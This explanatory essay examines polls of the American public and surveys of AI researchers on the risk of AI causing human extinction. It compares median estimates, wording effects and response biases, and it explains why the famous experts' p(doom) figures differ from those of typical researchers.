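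Some poll answers probably don't reflect settled beliefs. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025. Most said AI was likely to destroy humanity, but 61 percent also said it was likely never to surpass human intelligence, so more than a tenth must have said both. The two beliefs don't strictly conflict, since people could do terrible things with AI less intelligent than they are, but it seems more probable that many respondents hadn't thought about either question before and agreed with whatever sounded plausible.

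Headlines from September 2026 need the same caution. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) appeared on the same day and probably describe the same poll. The Express Tribune reported that about two-thirds see a moderate risk, which is a weaker claim than saying they are afraid.

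### Why concern can rise without becoming a priority

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, avoided comparing different groups by asking the same 3,008 American voters how likely AI was to cause human extinction and how important AI was to them as an issue. In May and June 2026, 27 percent said extinction from AI was likely, but just 6 percent listed AI among their top two issues. Of all respondents, 25 percent thought extinction was likely and left AI off their list.

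That leaves about 2 percent of voters, or some 60 people in the sample, who both expected extinction and made AI a priority. The rest of the 6 percent who made AI a priority did not think it likely to kill everyone, so most of this group seem to have had other reasons for their concern.

These results are compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's. Their participants rated each danger separately, so the rating for one could rise without changing the ranking. Suppose a reader scores extinction at 2.5 out of 5 and misinformation at 3.8. If a few headlines raise the extinction score to 2.8, the reader has become more worried about extinction but still worries more about misinformation. A question about the two most important issues would miss this change, since respondents would also be weighing AI against prices, healthcare and crime.

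The experiment also measured people soon after they had read five headlines on one subject. Outside an experiment, they would read about many other things that day. The fall in YouGov's figures during 2023 and 2024 also suggests that worry about extinction can fade. Many people may leave extinction off their list because they can't see what a politician could do about it, or because they expect it to happen long after the next election.

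Jain thinks the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see AI affect their own lives, and that opinion could then change very quickly. He compared it with abortion, where polls did not show how badly overturning *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. His poll contains some evidence for this view. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

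## Surveys of researchers: how wide the range of views is

News reports have given the public two incompatible accounts of what AI researchers think about extinction, and surveys of researchers don't fit either one well. In April 2026, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer said, without citing a survey, that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of "imminent danger to the entire species". Other reports quote Geoffrey Hinton or Jacob Coxon as if most of the profession shared their fears. People have been arguing about how to read the surveys for at least ten years.

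### A poll about dates

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in MIT Technology Review that few of the people best placed to know believe AI is a threat to humanity. He criticised Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for relying on surveys to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, and he offered a poll of his own. That March, the main American AI association had sent 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long and significant contributions, Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

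According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent in more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so by that definition 92.5 percent of respondents shared his view that superintelligence is beyond it.

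Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the poll hadn't asked about danger. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and he thought the danger serious. They pointed out that Etzioni could have used the same replies to announce that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

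A researcher's forecast of when superintelligence will arrive doesn't show how worried they are about it. They can expect it in 2060 and dread it, or expect it in 2030 and look forward to it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) provides better, though imperfect, evidence of concern. It reports a survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. More than half of the most cited AI researchers who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. But "on balance bad" could mean mass unemployment, so the figure doesn't show how many of them took extinction seriously.

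Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still insisted that scientists should use data to assess the risk, and he agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

### What expert panels said in 2026

Newer surveys include direct questions about danger. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers from May and June 2026. One question was how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The table shows the median expert's answer, with half of the experts above it and half below.

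| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who thought these two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would put the chance by 2100 at about 6 percent. Extinction is much more extreme than the death of a tenth of humanity, so the experts would presumably consider it less likely.

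These answers support the Post's sentence if "imminent" means within the next few years, but not the broader claim that most experts reject the warnings. The typical expert on this panel sees a one-in-ten chance that AI kills more than 800 million people if progress is rapid.

The experts were also more worried than the public about smaller disasters. The median expert saw a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, while the median member of the public saw a 35 percent chance. We would expect the reverse if alarm about AI came mainly from ignorance.

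The panel is not a sample of AI researchers, however. In the round covered by LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), only 63 of the 277 experts were computer scientists. The others were economists, industry professionals and research staff at think tanks. That mix may suit questions about how societies would cope with AI, but the panel's median answers could differ from those of people who build AI.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is striking because many of their careers depend on AI progress. But a researcher could want to slow down to protect jobs or elections, so the result doesn't show how many fear extinction. The figure also combines researchers who would accept Dario Amodei's modest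 slowdown with those who want Yudkowsky's ban.

Experts also disagree about which danger matters most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have got 12.5 percent, so the leading concern was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance. The five-year limit gave experts who fear a superintelligence in the 2030s a reason to choose something else.

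### The survey of 2,778 authors

The most widely quoted survey dates from October 2023, when AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of the 2,778 who replied, about 15 percent of those invited.

About half of the respondents estimated the probability that future progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Severe disempowerment covers a future in which people survive but never regain control. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. A quarter of the respondents estimated the probability of either outcome within the next 100 years, and their median was also 5 percent. The remaining quarter estimated the probability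 that human inability to control AI would cause either outcome, and their median was 10 percent.

The last result is odd because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a loss of control may have raised estimates by bringing a vivid story to mind. The difference in opinion is also smaller than the doubling suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 or 10 percent, so a fairly small change in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

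Wording had a much larger effect on dates. Researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same odds for machines being able to do every job only by 2116, even though jobs are made up of tasks. The date for every task also moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, from 2060 to 2047. The extinction probabilities that researchers gave in 2023 may be just as out of date, because they had not seen AI prove famous theorems.

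Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Campaigners have stretched this finding too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites the 38 percent in a passage arguing that there is "broad consensus" about a significant threat of catastrophe. But 38 percent is a minority, and the question asked respondents to assume that someone had already built AI that outperforms people at every task.

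Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. About a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48) therefore held both views.

### One set of answers, two headlines

Suppose 100 researchers estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction. The answers below are invented, but their median and mean are close to those of the 2023 survey.

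| Answer | Number of researchers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 5% | 25 |
| 10% | 15 |
| 30% | 10 |
| 60% | 10 |
| 90% | 5 |

Of the 100 researchers, 85 put the chance of extinction below 50 percent, so a newspaper could report that 85 percent think it unlikely. A campaigner could use the same answers to say that 40 percent see at least a one-in-ten chance. The median answer is 5 percent, but the average is about 16 percent, and nearly two thirds of that average comes from the fifteen people who answered 60 or 90 percent.

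These statements are all true, but they are useful for different purposes. "Most think it unlikely" is relevant to whether to expect extinction, but "Forty percent see at least one chance in ten" matters more when deciding whether to spend money preventing it, because people spend money on unlikely risks, as when they insure their houses against fire.

### Top worries at University College London

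*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers from June and July 2024. The team, at University College London, thought that surveys like the one by AI Impacts treat researchers as if they could predict the future and hide their uncertainty. So they asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities, and sorted the written answers into about 50 topics.

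Only 3.4 percent of the researchers named existential risk as a concern, fewer than named hype (5.1 percent). They most often named malicious use (10.6 percent), ahead of misuse (9.9 percent) and misinformation (8.8 percent). They were also far more positive about AI than the British public. Only 9 percent thought its risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28 percent in a public survey.

This is good evidence that extinction doesn't preoccupy most researchers, and that famous authors such as Yudkowsky are untypical in this respect. But Karanam, a member of the survey team, goes further than the question allows when she answers the title of her essay, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by saying that the survey "suggests not". She treats a question about priorities as a measure of concern, a mistake similar to the one Etzioni made with a question about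 dates. A researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Similarly, Jain found that four times as many American voters thought extinction from AI likely as put AI among their top two issues.

The ranking also depends on how the team divided the topics. It counted existential risk separately from "alignment and control" (4 percent), advanced AI (2 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) and the loss of human agency (1 percent). Together these five topics come to 12 percent, which would rank first. That total is an upper limit, because one answer could count under several topics and some respondents surely weren't thinking of extinction.

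### The famous estimates beside the survey

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the probabilities of doom that eleven well-known people have given. All except Yann LeCun put it at 10 percent or more, whereas only 38 to 51 percent of the researchers surveyed in 2023 did so. The table adds several statements from autumn 2026, when warnings by Coxon and Evan Hubinger prompted others to give figures.

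| Who | Stated chance | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% | Existential catastrophe |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | "Doom", undated |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | Over 80% | "Doom", undated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, undated |
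| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | All humans killed within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction |
| *Median author, AI Impacts survey, 2023* | *5% or 10%* | *Extinction or permanent disempowerment* |
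| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | "Doom", undated |

Bengio, Amodei and Hinton are more concerned than the median researcher, but many researchers share their level of concern. Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky are at one extreme and LeCun is near the other. The typical author in the survey is therefore closer to Hubinger than to LeCun or Yudkowsky. A debate between Yudkowsky and LeCun would show viewers how widely researchers disagree but leave out the views of most of the field.

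Famous estimates are likely to be higher than those in a survey, because reporters rarely ask for a number from someone who thinks the subject is silly, and a researcher who privately puts the risk at 1 percent has little reason to announce it.

The numbers are also less precise than they look. Hinton's estimate has varied over the years, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists it as 50 percent. Klainerman points out in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that Irving gave no date and that Williams's 70 percent depends on governments and companies doing nothing. The 46 percent that many such lists give for Paul Christiano is his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in those years at 20 percent.

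Some people in the field avoid numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano in September as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That sounds more urgent than his earlier figure of 46 percent, but it doesn't show whether he now thinks the risk is higher. People also react differently to the same number. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, in The Jerusalem Post, reported that Nanda called his own 10 percent "ridiculously high".

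### What they disagree about

Two people who put the risk from AI at 1 percent and 90 percent might disagree about how AI works, how fast it will improve or how much human survival matters. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed every episode of Lex Fridman's podcast from 2018 to March 2026 to find out which of these disagreements explains such different estimates. They first published the analysis in December 2025 and have since revised it.

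They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into five kinds: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. For existential risk, they then paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. They used the models to look for root disagreements in each conflicting pair, meaning disagreements that would remain even if the two speakers settled another one.

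Of the root disagreements, 40 percent were about causes, 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about current facts and 11 percent about values. Causes and forecasts made up smaller shares of the premises, at 29 and 11 percent, while current facts made up a larger share, at 39 percent.

LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree on what AI can do now and agree that extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, so engineers will have time to add safeguards, and he thinks that many well-behaved AI systems would restrain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems to start modifying themselves, and he thinks there would be no chance to recover from the first fatal mistake. The founders of Mechanize had much the same dispute about gradual progress with Yudkowsky and Soares.

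Koçak and colleagues infer that research could narrow some of the gap, because evidence can settle claims about causes, and forecasts eventually prove right or wrong. That seems too hopeful about the central question, since there is no safe way to test whether people would recover from losing control of a superintelligence, even if evidence can show whether AI improves gradually. Guests on a long technical podcast may also argue about values less than other people do. A company that accepts a 5 percent risk to everyone for profit is making a value judgment, whatever its engineers believe about causes.

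Discussion alone doesn't seem to close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's project *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. According to Koçak and colleagues, months of structured discussion brought the groups little closer together. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters and all of the concerned participants were experts on the subject, so each side could suspect the other of lacking the relevant skill.

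Some researchers may disagree partly because they haven't encountered the argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Seventy-eight percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's claim that power is useful for almost any goal. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

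People who already fear AI are more likely to read about it, so their fear may come before their familiarity with the terms. Explaining the argument to sceptics might therefore not make them worry. LeCun, for example, knows it well and rejects it. An experiment that explained instrumental convergence to some researchers, chosen at random, and then asked all of them to put a probability on the risk from AI would show how much familiarity matters.

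About 100 experts wrote the International AI Safety Report for governments under Bengio's leadership, and they had to describe such disagreements in words they could all accept. Its first edition, in January 2025, said that opinions on losing control of AI within several years varied greatly. Some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. This summary is fairer to minority views than a single median. Unlike a survey, however, it doesn't show how many experts hold each view, so a minister could assume the three groups are equal in size.

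### Who counts as an expert, and who replies

Etzioni surveyed eminent fellows, AI Impacts surveyed people with papers at leading venues, and O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of an online archive. The last group includes social scientists who study AI and doctors or physicists who apply it. Different groups have the relevant knowledge for different steps of the argument, because biology and politics matter as well as machine learning. All three groups probably underrepresent engineers at AI companies that publish little. In the London survey, 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations.

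Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, who objected that AI Impacts left out the leading AI ethics conferences. Including them would probably have lowered the share of respondents preoccupied with extinction. Mitchell ignored her own invitation to take the survey because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association whose fellows Etzioni polled, declined because he thought many questions assumed the outlook of people who fear extinction.

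If enough sceptics behaved like Dietterich, the survey would exaggerate concern. If researchers who would give at least a 10 percent chance were three times as likely to reply as the others, a true share of 17 percent would show up as 38 percent. At the extreme, if everyone who didn't reply would have answered below 10 percent, the true share would be just under 6 percent of those invited.

Grace gives good reasons in *FAQ* to doubt a bias that large. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to take part, and about 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median answer of 5 percent, and people that uninterested are unlikely to have replied out of fear.

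Some of the survey's numbers have little thought behind them. Someone who can't remember considering the subject has no worked-out probability to report, and may say 5 percent because it sounds small. In *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, one contributor doubts that such a number represents any belief most machine learning researchers hold. The survey is still good evidence that most of them don't dismiss the possibility when asked, but much weaker evidence that the risk is nearer 5 percent than 1 or 20.

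The London survey is more prone to this kind of bias. It offered no payment, and only about 4 percent of its 99,516 invitations produced usable responses (4,260). The published response rate of 7.6 percent includes everyone who started the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the whole field. Nobody knows whether this raises or lowers the 3.4 percent figure, since researchers who are worried about AI risk and those who are tired of hearing about it both have a reason to reply.

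Self-selection can affect survey results far more than wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed a Harvard audience before a public event on the subject, using a slightly altered version of the main AI Impacts question. The audience's median answer was about 50 percent, compared with the researchers' 5 percent. Two years of rapid AI progress and the altered wording may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably already worried.
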